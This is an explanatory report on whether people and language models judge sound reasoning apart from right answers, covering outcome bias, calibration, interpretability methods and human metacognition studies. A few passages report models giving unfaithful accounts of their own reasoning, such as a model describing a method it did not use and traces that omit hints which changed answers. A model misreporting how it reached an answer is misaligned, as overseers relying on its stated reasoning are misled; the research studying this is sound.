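# Sound reasoning and right answers: whether language models judge the two separately

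## Sound reasoning, right answers and how confidence in each is measured

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists among its uses planning a mental effort, spotting errors, revising a strategy and accepting or rejecting a conclusion. Metacognitive monitoring is the part of metacognition that assesses how well one's thinking is going, will go or has gone. A person who has just finished a calculation can judge whether the reasoning was sound and whether the answer is right. These two judgments usually agree because sound reasoning tends to produce right answers, and people seldom need to separate them in everyday life.

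The same questions arise for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on huge collections of text to predict how a text continues, and many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. A model will give a percentage when a user asks how sure it is, but it is hard to tell from the number alone whether it reflects the quality of the reasoning, the probability that the answer is right, or both. The distinction matters to someone such as an engineer who plans to reuse the method on the next problem, and so needs sound reasoning as well as a right answer.

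### Four combinations

Suppose four friends share a restaurant bill of £84 and one of them, Ana, works out what each owes.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Ana divides 84 by 4 and gets £21. | Ana divides 84 by 4 and gets £21, but the bill includes a bottle of wine that nobody at the table ordered. |
| Flawed reasoning | Ana misreads the total as 63, forgets to count herself, divides by 3 and gets £21. | Ana forgets to count herself, divides 84 by 3 and gets £28. |

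When Ana misreads the total and also miscounts the friends, her mistakes cancel out and she gets the right answer. Logic textbooks contain many cases like this, in which a bad argument has a true conclusion. A flaw in an argument therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is false. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an argument that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives there, so he is a pope. The premises and conclusion are all true, but the same form of argument would also lead to the conclusion that the Earth is a basketball, because all basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

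Sound reasoning can reach a wrong answer because of a false premise, as with the wine on Ana's bill. In the encyclopedia's example, all toasters are items of gold and all items of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The inference is faultless. Sound reasoning can also reach a wrong answer through bad luck. A deductive argument is meant to guarantee its conclusion, whereas an inductive one, according to Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*, is meant only to provide some grounds for it, and good grounds sometimes lead to a false conclusion. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Choosing surgery may well be reasonable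 even if he then dies from it.

Logicians call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true, so its conclusion must also be true. Here we use a weaker sense, in which reasoning is sound if its steps support the conclusion given the information the reasoner had. The difference affects how experiments are designed. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built sets of worked mathematics solutions for three of the four combinations of sound or unsound reasoning with a right or wrong answer. They had no set for sound reasoning with a wrong answer, because true premises and correct arithmetic always lead to a right answer. Testing that combination requires a false premise or a question that involves chance.

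### Process judgment and result confidence

A process judgment is an assessment of whether the reasoning behind an answer was sound. Result confidence is an estimated probability that the answer is correct. People have feelings about both, based on cues such as how easily an answer came. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces a classification by Goupil and Proust in which feelings of error, incoherence and confusion are evaluations of a process, while feelings of being right, "eureka" feelings and retrospective confidence are evaluations of a result.

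A little probability connects the two judgments. Let s be the probability that the reasoning was sound, a the chance of a right answer when it was sound, and b the chance of a right answer when it was not. Then

P(right) = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose a student answers a hard multiple-choice problem and thinks there is only a 20% chance that the reasoning is sound (s = 0.2). Sound reasoning would almost certainly lead to the right answer (a = 0.98), and unsound reasoning would still have a 30% chance of doing so (b = 0.3). The overall chance of a right answer is then 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.436, so the student can consistently be 20% confident in the reasoning and nearly 44% confident in the answer.

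The gap between sound reasoning and right answers can be far wider. If nine in ten statements in a true-or-false quiz are true, a contestant who says "true" every time can be 90% confident in each answer without reasoning about the statement. Conversely, a gambler who bets on heads at even money, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, reasons soundly but loses four bets in ten.

Now suppose the teacher marks the student's answer correct. Result confidence goes straight to 1. The process judgment should rise too, but only to the share of right answers that come from sound reasoning, which is what Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, prescribes:

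P(sound, given right) = s·a / P(right) = 0.196 / 0.436 ≈ 0.45

The student is still more likely than not to have made a mistake. If the teacher had marked the answer wrong, the probability of sound reasoning would have dropped to 0.004/0.564, or less than 1%.

How strongly a right answer is evidence of sound reasoning depends on how a compares with b. If the problem had asked for a number instead of offering options, unsound reasoning might have produced the right one only once in a hundred tries. With b = 0.01 and everything else unchanged, a right answer raises the probability of sound reasoning from 0.2 to 0.96. When a equals b, whether the answer is right carries no information about the reasoning. A judge who has already checked every step, and so has s at 0 or 1, should leave it there whether or not the answer is right.

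A right answer is legitimate evidence of sound reasoning for anyone who cannot fully inspect the steps. Baron and Hershey argued the same about decisions. A judge who does not know what the decision maker knew may reasonably learn something from the outcome. For example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident can fairly suspect a bad decision. The inference becomes an error, which they called outcome bias, once the judge has all the relevant information the decision maker had.

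People do make the error of judging the reasoning behind a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students the full facts of medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A physician's decision to perform a heart operation averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, but the bias also appeared when the patient made the decision, though it was smaller, averaging 0.48 points. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Participants who said that outcomes should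 not count still showed a difference of 0.64, though with a wide margin of error. Participants in these cases judged someone else's decision, so the results don't directly show how people judge their own reasoning.

A language model that rates a solution higher because its answer is right may be making a fair inference if it can't see the steps, but an error if it can. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the models could see the steps and still often accepted flawed reasoning when the answer was right.

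### What "process" means in a language model

When someone works out a sum on paper, the reasoning is easy to point to. A language model's "process" can mean the text it writes, the computation that produces its answer, or the relation between them. Three properties need separate names: validity, faithfulness and reliability.

Validity is a property of the reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the steps a model writes out before its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Someone without access to the model can check this by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker.

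Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong. For example, if a model writes that three people share £63, and its answer of £21 does depend on those figures, the trace is faithful but invalid, and the answer is right.

The reverse case comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examines how the company's model Claude works internally. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude answered 95. The researchers found that one computational path in the model approximated the sum and another computed its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give the answer. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is valid and the answer is right, but the description does not match the computation.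 Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so it is not strictly a reasoning trace, but a trace written before the answer can also fail to match the computation.

To test faithfulness, Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains why reading the trace is not enough. A model's written steps may match the correct chain every time even if the model reached its answer some other way and made up the steps to fit. Suppose the prompt is (3 + 4) × 2 and the model writes 7 × 2 and then 14. An experimenter can replace 7 × 2 with 9 × 2 and let the model answer again. An answer of 18 means the model was working from the written step, while an answer of 14 means it was working from the prompt.

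Researchers do not always keep these terms apart. The instructions for one task in *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning, call a step "unfaithful" if it does not follow logically from the steps before it, which is a failure of validity. Faithfulness is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that less faithful answers tended to come with greater uncertainty, but neither of its main measures of unfaithfulness had a consistently clear link with correctness across datasets and models. Faithfulness also varies widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) slipped hints into questions for 12 openly available models. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

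Reliability is a property of the computation and depends on its track record. The idea comes from reliabilism, an approach to justified belief that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) surveys. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process behind it mostly yields true beliefs. Confused reasoning that happens to reach a truth fails this test, because it usually leads to falsehoods. An inference's conclusions can be no more reliable than its inputs, so Goldman required only conditional reliability of inference, meaning that it should mostly yield truths when it starts from truths. Ana's division meets this requirement with or without the wine.

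Laurence BonJour describes a man called Norman who has perfectly accurate clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. BonJour meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, since Norman's beliefs seem unjustified, but it also shows that a process can reliably produce right answers without producing reasons for them.

Another difficulty is what philosophers call the generality problem. Every act of thought belongs to many types of process, and each type has its own success rate. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it could be counted as adding two-digit numbers, doing arithmetic without written steps, or answering a question in English. Any reliability figure therefore depends on which class of questions was chosen to measure it.

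Reliability is a rate of right answers. If a model gets 97% of two-digit sums right, a user who knows nothing else about a particular sum should have 0.97 confidence in its result, and asking about the process adds little. Judgments of the process and confidence in the result differ much more when soundness means validity, because a trace can then be invalid even though its answer is right.

### Calibration and AUROC

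*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the standard measures for two qualities of confidence. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the observed rate of correct answers. A model that gives ten answers with 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if eight are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only five are. To calculate the expected calibration error, a single figure for calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, usually giving more weight to bins with more answers. For example, suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten at 60% and gets six right. The gaps are 0.2 and zero, so the error over all twenty answers is 0.1.

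AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

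A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving all five confidences in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but ruin the calibration. Steyvers and Peters give the older model GPT-3.5 as a real example. On multiple-choice questions, it had an AUROC of 0.778, a modest separation, and was overconfident.

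Either measure works for process judgments once someone has labelled each solution as sound or flawed, but the result depends heavily on which solutions are chosen. Suppose a score depends only on the answer, and is 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. In a set of ten solutions, five are sound with right answers, four are flawed with wrong answers and one is flawed with a right answer. On this set, the score has an AUROC of 0.90 as a detector of sound reasoning, even though it ignores the reasoning. With equal numbers of all four combinations, its AUROC falls to 0.5. A high AUROC on ordinary schoolwork is therefore very weak evidence that a model distinguishes sound reasoning from right answers.

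### Inside the model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and researchers usually work with logarithms so that they can add instead of multiply. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, their log-probabilities are about −0.22 and −0.11. These add up to −0.33, which is a probability of 0.72. Log-probability confidence is computed from such figures. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, and the two can differ.

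Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the usual architecture. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each position separately. The model adds the output of both blocks to a running total called the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much each component contributed to the final prediction.

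A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) says there is a large body of evidence that models represent many features as directions in the space of activations, which is the premise of linear probing. To build a probe for validity, a researcher records activations while the model reads valid and flawed solutions, fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups, and tests it on new solutions, often with AUROC. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe trained on solutions where valid reasoning and right answers coincide may also have learned to detect right answers instead of validity.

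Researchers can also steer a model instead of only reading its activations. They add a multiple of some direction to the activations as the model runs and watch how the output changes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude was completing a rhyming couplet and had activated the concept "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers subtracted that concept, Claude ended the line with "habit". When they added "green", it ended the line with "green", which broke the rhyme.

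Activation patching replaces a model's activations from one run with those from another. The two runs differ in a single respect, such as whether the solution the model reads ends in the right answer. If the swap changes the output, the patched activations carried something that affected it. Anthropic did something similar when it asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude normally answers "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" after the researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California. This is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step of identifying the state to reach its answer.

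## The cues behind people's sense that their thinking went well

Someone who has just solved a puzzle usually has a sense of how well their thinking went, even though they can't inspect it the way a researcher inspects a model's activations. Psychologists first studied the source of such a sense in research on memory.

In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) contrasts two explanations of how people judge their own learning. In the experiments he discusses, people study pairs of words and, after each pair, estimate the chance that they will later recall the second word when shown the first. Psychologists call this estimate a judgment of learning. According to the direct-access hypothesis, studying a pair leaves a memory trace, and people can detect how strong it is. Their judgments would then be accurate because recall depends on the same trace.

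Koriat argued instead for cue utilization. On this account, people can't observe the memory trace directly, so they infer their chance of recall from cues that usually go with good memory, such as how closely the two words are related or how easily a word comes to mind. These judgments predict later recall only as well as the cues do, and a mistaken belief about how memory works can make them consistently too high or too low.

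Koriat distinguished intrinsic, extrinsic and mnemonic cues. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as how related two words are. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions or the learner's technique. Mnemonic cues are internal experiences, such as a word's familiarity. People can reason explicitly from intrinsic and extrinsic cues, for example by telling themselves that they will remember a pair because they have seen it twice, but mnemonic cues mostly work without deliberate reasoning. Koriat describes research in which people who had seen the answers to general-knowledge questions in advance recalled them faster and were more confident. He suggests that the extra speed may explain the greater confidence.

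Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan, whose results Koriat reports, had people study related pairs until they had recalled them twice and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them eight times. People gave the related pairs higher judgments but later remembered the unrelated pairs better. This reversal is harder to reconcile with direct access than a weak link between judgments and recall, which could result from whatever happens between study and test. In Koriat's own four experiments, the difficulty of a pair affected judgments and recall about equally, while repetition and longer study affected recall more than judgments. Practice made people underconfident but also better at telling which words they would recall. Koriat attributed this improvement to a shift towards mnemonic cues, which reflect what a person has learned.

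Ackerman (2019), in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, writes that people cannot directly "read" the quality of their own cognitive processing. They judge it from beliefs about themselves ("I am bad at this type of task"), knowledge about the task, such as whether there is time pressure, and their experience of working on each problem.

### From first glance to final answer

Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, built a framework for how people monitor and control their reasoning, which links each judgment to a decision. They compare monitoring to a thermostat, which tracks the temperature and can signal the furnace to start or stop. Similarly, a person's certainty or doubt about a problem influences whether they put in more effort.

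| Judgment | When it arises | What the person assesses | Decision it may govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial judgment of solvability | After a brief look at the problem | Whether they, or anyone, can solve it | Start work, give up or seek help |
| Feeling of rightness | With the first answer that comes to mind | How right that answer feels | Keep the answer or reconsider |
| Intermediate confidence | During further work | The probability that the current candidate is correct | Give that answer, keep going or change strategy |
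| Final confidence | With the chosen answer | The probability that it is correct | Submit it, say "don't know" or seek help |

Ackerman and Thompson illustrate the sequence with an engineer designing a bridge. She has done similar work before, so she judges the task solvable and begins. Her first design feels only moderately right, so she looks for a better one. She is more confident in the second, but not confident enough to stop, and then realises that it exceeds the budget. A colleague helps her find other materials, and she moves on once she is confident in the result.

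The evidence for these links is uneven. In 2017, Ackerman and Thompson wrote that research on initial judgments of solvability was still in its infancy. Lauterman and Ackerman later tested these judgments with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing symbol in a grid. They made some puzzles unsolvable by mixing up the symbols, and gave people four seconds to judge whether each could be solved. According to Ackerman's review, the judgments predicted how long people later spent on a puzzle. They also followed the difficulty of the original puzzle, which was unrelated to whether the version shown could be solved.

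The feeling of rightness has had much more study. Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook introduced the two-response method in *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011). Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt. They then had as long as they liked to think again and give a final answer. The researchers ran four experiments:

- 60 people drew conclusions from "if" statements.
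- 48 people did a longer version of the same task, with three terms instead of two.
- 128 people judged which group a person belonged to, given a description of the person and the sizes of the groups.
- 64 people evaluated syllogisms, arguments with two premises such as "all chemists are artists".

In all four, when an answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and were more likely to change it. Answers that came faster also felt more right.

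In a handbook chapter, also from 2017 and also called *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson explain the results of the syllogism experiment. Suppose some artists are beekeepers and all chemists are artists. A simple shortcut is to pick the less informative of the quantifiers "some" and "all" and conclude that some beekeepers are chemists. This doesn't follow, because the artists who keep bees might not include any chemists. Participants responded faster to conclusions that fitted the shortcut and felt more strongly that their answers were right. They also spent less time rethinking those answers and changed fewer of them, whether or not the conclusions were valid. People therefore put more effort into rethinking answers that felt weak, which were not always the ones based on bad reasoning.

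These results are correlations, and a hard problem could cause both the weaker feeling and the longer rethinking. Ackerman and Thompson report that people often keep their first answer after reconsidering it, so when the final answer is right, it was often right from the start.

### When people stop thinking

According to a long-standing theory, the discrepancy reduction model, people set a target, such as 80% confidence, and work until they reach it. Their final confidence should then be about 80% on every problem, however long it took. In practice, people are usually less confident in answers that took them longer. Many psychologists explain this by fluency, meaning that people notice that an answer came slowly and infer that the problem was hard and the answer may be wrong.

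Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, proposed another explanation, the Diminishing Criterion Model. In this model, people do become more confident as they work on a problem, but they also lower the level of confidence they require before answering. Suppose a solver requires 90% confidence at first and lowers that requirement by one percentage point every second. On an easy problem, their confidence reaches 80% after 10 seconds, which is just enough, so they answer. On a hard one, it reaches only 50% after 40 seconds, but by then 50% is enough. Their confidence rose during both problems but was lower when they gave the slower answer. The model also includes a time limit, after which people stop however confident they are.

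Ackerman tracked the confidence of 44 students as they worked on problems such as finding a word that combines with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). Students rated their confidence three seconds into each problem, every 15 seconds after that, and once more with their answer. Half of them could also press a "don't know" button. Confidence rose as students worked on a problem, but final confidence was lowest for the answers that took longest. Students with the button began the second-quickest quarter of problems with an average confidence of 33% and kept thinking, but on the slowest quarter they submitted answers with the same average confidence.

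Students who give a rating of 33% early have more hope of progress than those who give it late, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the students had lowered their standard. But they could have pressed "don't know" on the slow problems, and they often answered instead. Ackerman found the same pattern with 40 students and 12 problems designed to suggest a wrong answer. In that experiment, only six of the 20 students who had the "don't know" button used it.

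A falling standard and fluency are hard to tell apart because both make people less confident in slow answers, and Ackerman's review allows that both may be at work. The shape of the relation between time and confidence offers one clue. Undorf and Ackerman (2017) found that time and confidence were linked only when confidence was above 50%. Below that, people spent about as long on a problem whatever their confidence, which is what a time limit would produce. In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov point out that the Diminishing Criterion Model is unusual in predicting a curve, since researchers often assume a straight line.

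The original model barely covers people who give up early. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) added a third stopping rule, which is that people who can decline to answer do so once their confidence falls below some floor. In the first of three experiments, participants chose an answer to each verbal analogy, rated their confidence and then decided whether to submit the answer or withdraw it. Among submitted answers, the average correlation between time and confidence ranged from −0.29 to −0.40 across the groups. Among withdrawn answers it was close to zero, so the floor seems to stay constant over time while the standard for submitting falls. Average confidence in withdrawn answers was 30% to 39%, and 30% to 37% of them were correct.

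### How the speed of an answer affects confidence

A correlation is not enough to show that people use a particular cue. Slower answers tend to be wrong more often, so if people are less confident in answers that took longer, they might be responding to the difficulty of the problem or to other cues rather than to the time. Ackerman's review recommends keeping the problem the same and changing only the suspected cue. If people's judgments change while their chance of being right does not, the cue is probably responsible.

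In 2010, Topolinski and Reber tested whether the timing of a proposed solution affects people's judgment of whether it is correct. Participants saw an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted both right and wrong solutions more often when the solution appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds. The delay was unrelated to whether the solution was correct, so this is strong evidence that timing itself affects the judgment. However, participants were judging solutions they were given, and people may treat their own answers differently.

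Ackerman and Zalmanov (2012) gave people a set of misleading problems. Some participants typed their own answers and others chose from four options. In both groups, the longer people took to answer, the less confident they were, and to a similar extent. This made sense in the multiple-choice group, because slower answers were also less often right. The participants who typed their answers were right about 40% of the time whether they answered quickly or slowly, but they still trusted their quick answers more. In a second study, with word puzzles, confidence fell with answering time both among right answers and among wrong ones.

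Not every kind of ease has this effect. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues compared how quickly an answer came to mind with how easy the problem was to read. Speed predicted the feeling of rightness. According to Ackerman's review, a harder font changed neither people's judgments nor their performance.

Response time is also an imperfect measure of how easily an answer came to mind, because it includes everything a person does before responding. In *Speed of Response does not Affect Feelings of Rightness in Reasoning*, Stewart investigated whether the speed of the whole response affects how right an answer feels, and concluded that it does not. Ease of thinking may therefore still matter, even if responding sooner doesn't make an answer feel more right.

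### Pronounceability, familiarity and conflict

Some cues mislead people. Topolinski, Bakhtiari and Erle (2016) scrambled words in ways that were easier or harder to pronounce, so that "episode" became either EDISEPO or IPSDEOE. They also included sets of letters that cannot form any word, and asked people which sets could be solved. People rated the pronounceable sets as solvable more often, whether or not the letters could form a word. But pronounceable anagrams are harder to solve, because people find it more difficult to rearrange the letters, so these judgments can't have directly reflected how well the solving would go.

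Ackerman and Beller (2017) found something similar with puzzles that ask for one word that combines with each of three others. People were more likely to judge a puzzle solvable if its words appear in many common phrases, even though such words make the puzzle harder by bringing more wrong answers to mind. People may rely on this cue because having a lot come to mind is often a good sign in memory tasks.

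People are also more confident when they reason about familiar material. Markovits, Thompson and Brisson (2015) gave people the same logical problems in familiar and made-up terms. A familiar problem might begin "If someone cuts their finger, the finger will bleed", and an abstract one, "If someone glebs, then they are brandup". Participants then judged, for example, whether a person who is brandup must have glebbed. That conclusion doesn't follow in either version, since something else could have made the finger bleed or the person brandup. The difference in confidence remained even after the researchers took account of whether people's answers were right.

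Familiar content can also make reasoning worse. Ackerman and Thompson note that people may let background knowledge influence what should be a question of logic, an effect related to belief bias. Other experiments have raised people's confidence by priming, which means exposing them to the material beforehand. The extra confidence comes from this exposure rather than from knowledge of the problem.

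Conflict between two candidate answers is a more useful cue. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, so the quick answer conflicts with the arithmetic. Conflict can also arise when a description suggests that someone is an engineer, but the person comes from a group of almost all lawyers.

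When 103 people solved four reasoning tasks in versions with and without conflicting answers, their first answers felt less right to them on the versions with conflict. People with high and low scores on a test of cognitive ability both showed this difference, but it was larger for those with high scores. Ackerman and Thompson report that problems with conflicting answers also take longer and produce more errors, so lower confidence is the right response. Cue utilization allows for this because a judgment inferred from a reliable cue can be accurate.

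People may not know which cue made them confident. Ackerman and Thompson point out the apparent paradox that deliberate reasoning may start and stop because of cues the reasoner isn't aware of using.

### Insight and the truth of a statement

Some answers arrive with a sudden "aha". When researchers track people's confidence during a task, they see it spike at these moments, whereas it rises gradually before other solutions. Ahas usually accompany correct ideas, so they are a reasonable cue that an idea is right. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) asked in *The dark side of Eureka* whether an aha could also make an unrelated idea seem true.

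Researchers gave 300 people factual statements in which one word was an anagram, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" (Indiana Public Media, 2023). Participants unscrambled the word and then rated how true the statement was. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even when the statements were false. The effect was especially large, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an aha moment. Solving an anagram is no evidence that the statement containing it is true, but some of the participants' well-founded certainty about the solution seems to have spread to the statement.

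The same group replicated the result and extended it to beliefs about the world in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues). In the first experiment, 3,000 people rated such beliefs as truer when they solved an anagram and had an aha moment. In the second, with 1,564 people, the effect occurred only if the aha moment and the statement came at the same time. This makes it less likely that solving anagrams simply puts people in an agreeable mood, because such a mood would probably also affect a statement that came a little later.

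### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the reasoning

Most of these experiments asked people how likely an answer was to be right, not whether their reasoning was sound. Ackerman asked students, "How confident are you that your answer is correct?" Topolinski and Reber asked participants to judge whether solutions were correct, and Laukkonen and colleagues asked participants to rate whether statements were true. Ackerman and Thompson describe monitoring as an assessment of how well a process has gone or will go, but they define both intermediate and final confidence as the probability that an answer is correct, which this report calls result confidence.

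A person who guesses on a multiple-choice problem can have some confidence in the answer without thinking their reasoning was sound. Speed and familiarity may well affect how people judge their reasoning as well as their confidence in the answer, but an experiment that collects only one rating can't separate the two effects.

Some of the other measures are closer to a process judgment. A judgment of solvability is about the problem and is made before any reasoning. The feeling of rightness is about the first answer, although a person who doubts how they reached it might well give it a low rating. Rethinking time is ambiguous in the same way, since people may reconsider because they doubt the answer or because they noticed a weak step. A feeling of error, the sense of having made a mistake, is closer to the process, but researchers usually test it by checking whether the answer was wrong.

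Ratings of understanding come closest, because they concern a person's grasp of how something works, which need not involve a single right answer. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) used them to demonstrate what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

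People rated their understanding higher before writing the explanations than after. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A person can check whether they know a capital by trying to recall it, but with a zipper they can mistake familiarity for understanding until they have to explain how it works step by step.

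*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another explanation for the high first ratings. People may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. People may therefore answer an easier question about use instead of the hard one about mechanism. If so, part of the later drop comes from people understanding the question better rather than discovering gaps in their knowledge.

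The drop in ratings may not depend on the particular steps, either. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also lowered their ratings after explaining something unrelated. Trying to explain a zipper could lower a person's rating of how well they understand earthquakes, without revealing any gaps in that understanding. Researchers who ask people to write out their reasoning and then rate it face the same problem. A comparison group that explains something unrelated would help separate doubts about the reasoning from a general loss of confidence.

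## When people's confidence and accuracy come apart

According to Ackerman's review, a cue is easiest to identify when people's judgments change but their chance of being right does not. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) defines such a dissociation as higher confidence in one condition than in another despite equal or lower accuracy. For example, someone might be equally good at telling apples from oranges and apples from peaches in blurry pictures, but consistently more confident when the choice is between apples and oranges.

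Overconfidence is less informative than a dissociation, in which confidence differs between two conditions without a matching difference in accuracy. Someone who reports 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time may just tend to give high ratings. That tendency would raise their ratings in both conditions, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

Rahnev counts well over 50 studies of perception from the last 15 years that report dissociations between confidence and accuracy. He groups them by whether experimenters changed the stimulus, the task or the brain, and distinguishes six types.

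| Type | What experimenters did, for example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strength | Strengthened the evidence for both options | Confidence usually rose while accuracy stayed the same |
| Attention and peripheral vision | Drew attention to a pattern before it appeared | Accuracy rose but confidence didn't; in other studies confidence rose more than accuracy |
| Number of options | Asked which shape was largest and added one that was obviously too small | Confidence rose on difficult trials while accuracy stayed the same |
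| Context | Made the previous trial easier | Confidence rose on the current trial while accuracy stayed the same |
| Beliefs and instructions | Told people during training that they had done better than others | Confidence was higher in the later test, but accuracy was not |
| Brain stimulation | Applied a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex | Accuracy fell and confidence rose |

### Similar pictures, large print and strong patterns

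In 1981, Endel Tulving reported what may be the earliest dissociation between confidence and accuracy. Participants studied halves of pictures. In the test, they saw a studied half next to a new one and tried to pick the one they had studied. The new half came either from the same picture or from a different picture whose other half they had also studied. People chose correctly more often when both halves came from the same picture, but they were less confident. Heathcote, Freeman and colleagues replicated the dissociation with faces in *A dissociation between similarity effects in episodic face recognition* (2009).

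A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose people choose the half that seems more familiar, and are more confident when the gap in familiarity is larger. Two halves of one picture have a lot in common, so the gap between them varies little from one picture to the next. If the gap follows a bell curve and favours the studied half by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, people choose correctly 84% of the time, and the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, is 1.17. For halves of different pictures, the gap might still average 1 but have a standard deviation of 2. People then choose correctly 69% of the time, but the average size of the gap rises to 1.79. They are more confident because the gaps are larger, even though more of them favour the wrong half.

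In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, Rhodes and Castel (2008) showed 20 students a list of nouns, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point type. After each word, students made a judgment of learning, rating from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they would recall it. Ratings averaged 61 for the large words and 49 for the small ones, but the students recalled the two about equally well.

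Rhodes and Castel then tested how far the effect would persist:

- 28 students went through the procedure twice, with new words the second time. They gave the large words higher ratings on both occasions.
- Another 28 students studied pairs of words, some related and some not. Related pairs received an average rating of 75 and unrelated pairs 26, but large print still added about 3.5 points.
- The researchers told 54 students in advance that the size of a word doesn't affect memory. These students still gave large words an average of 48 and small words 44.
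- 18 students rated how likely they were to forget each word. They gave large words lower ratings, so people in the other experiments weren't just matching large words to large numbers.

After the warning experiment, 17 of the 54 students said that size had influenced their ratings. The effect was about as strong among the other 37, who apparently used size as a cue without knowing it. The warning seemed to help, since the effect was much smaller than in the original experiment.

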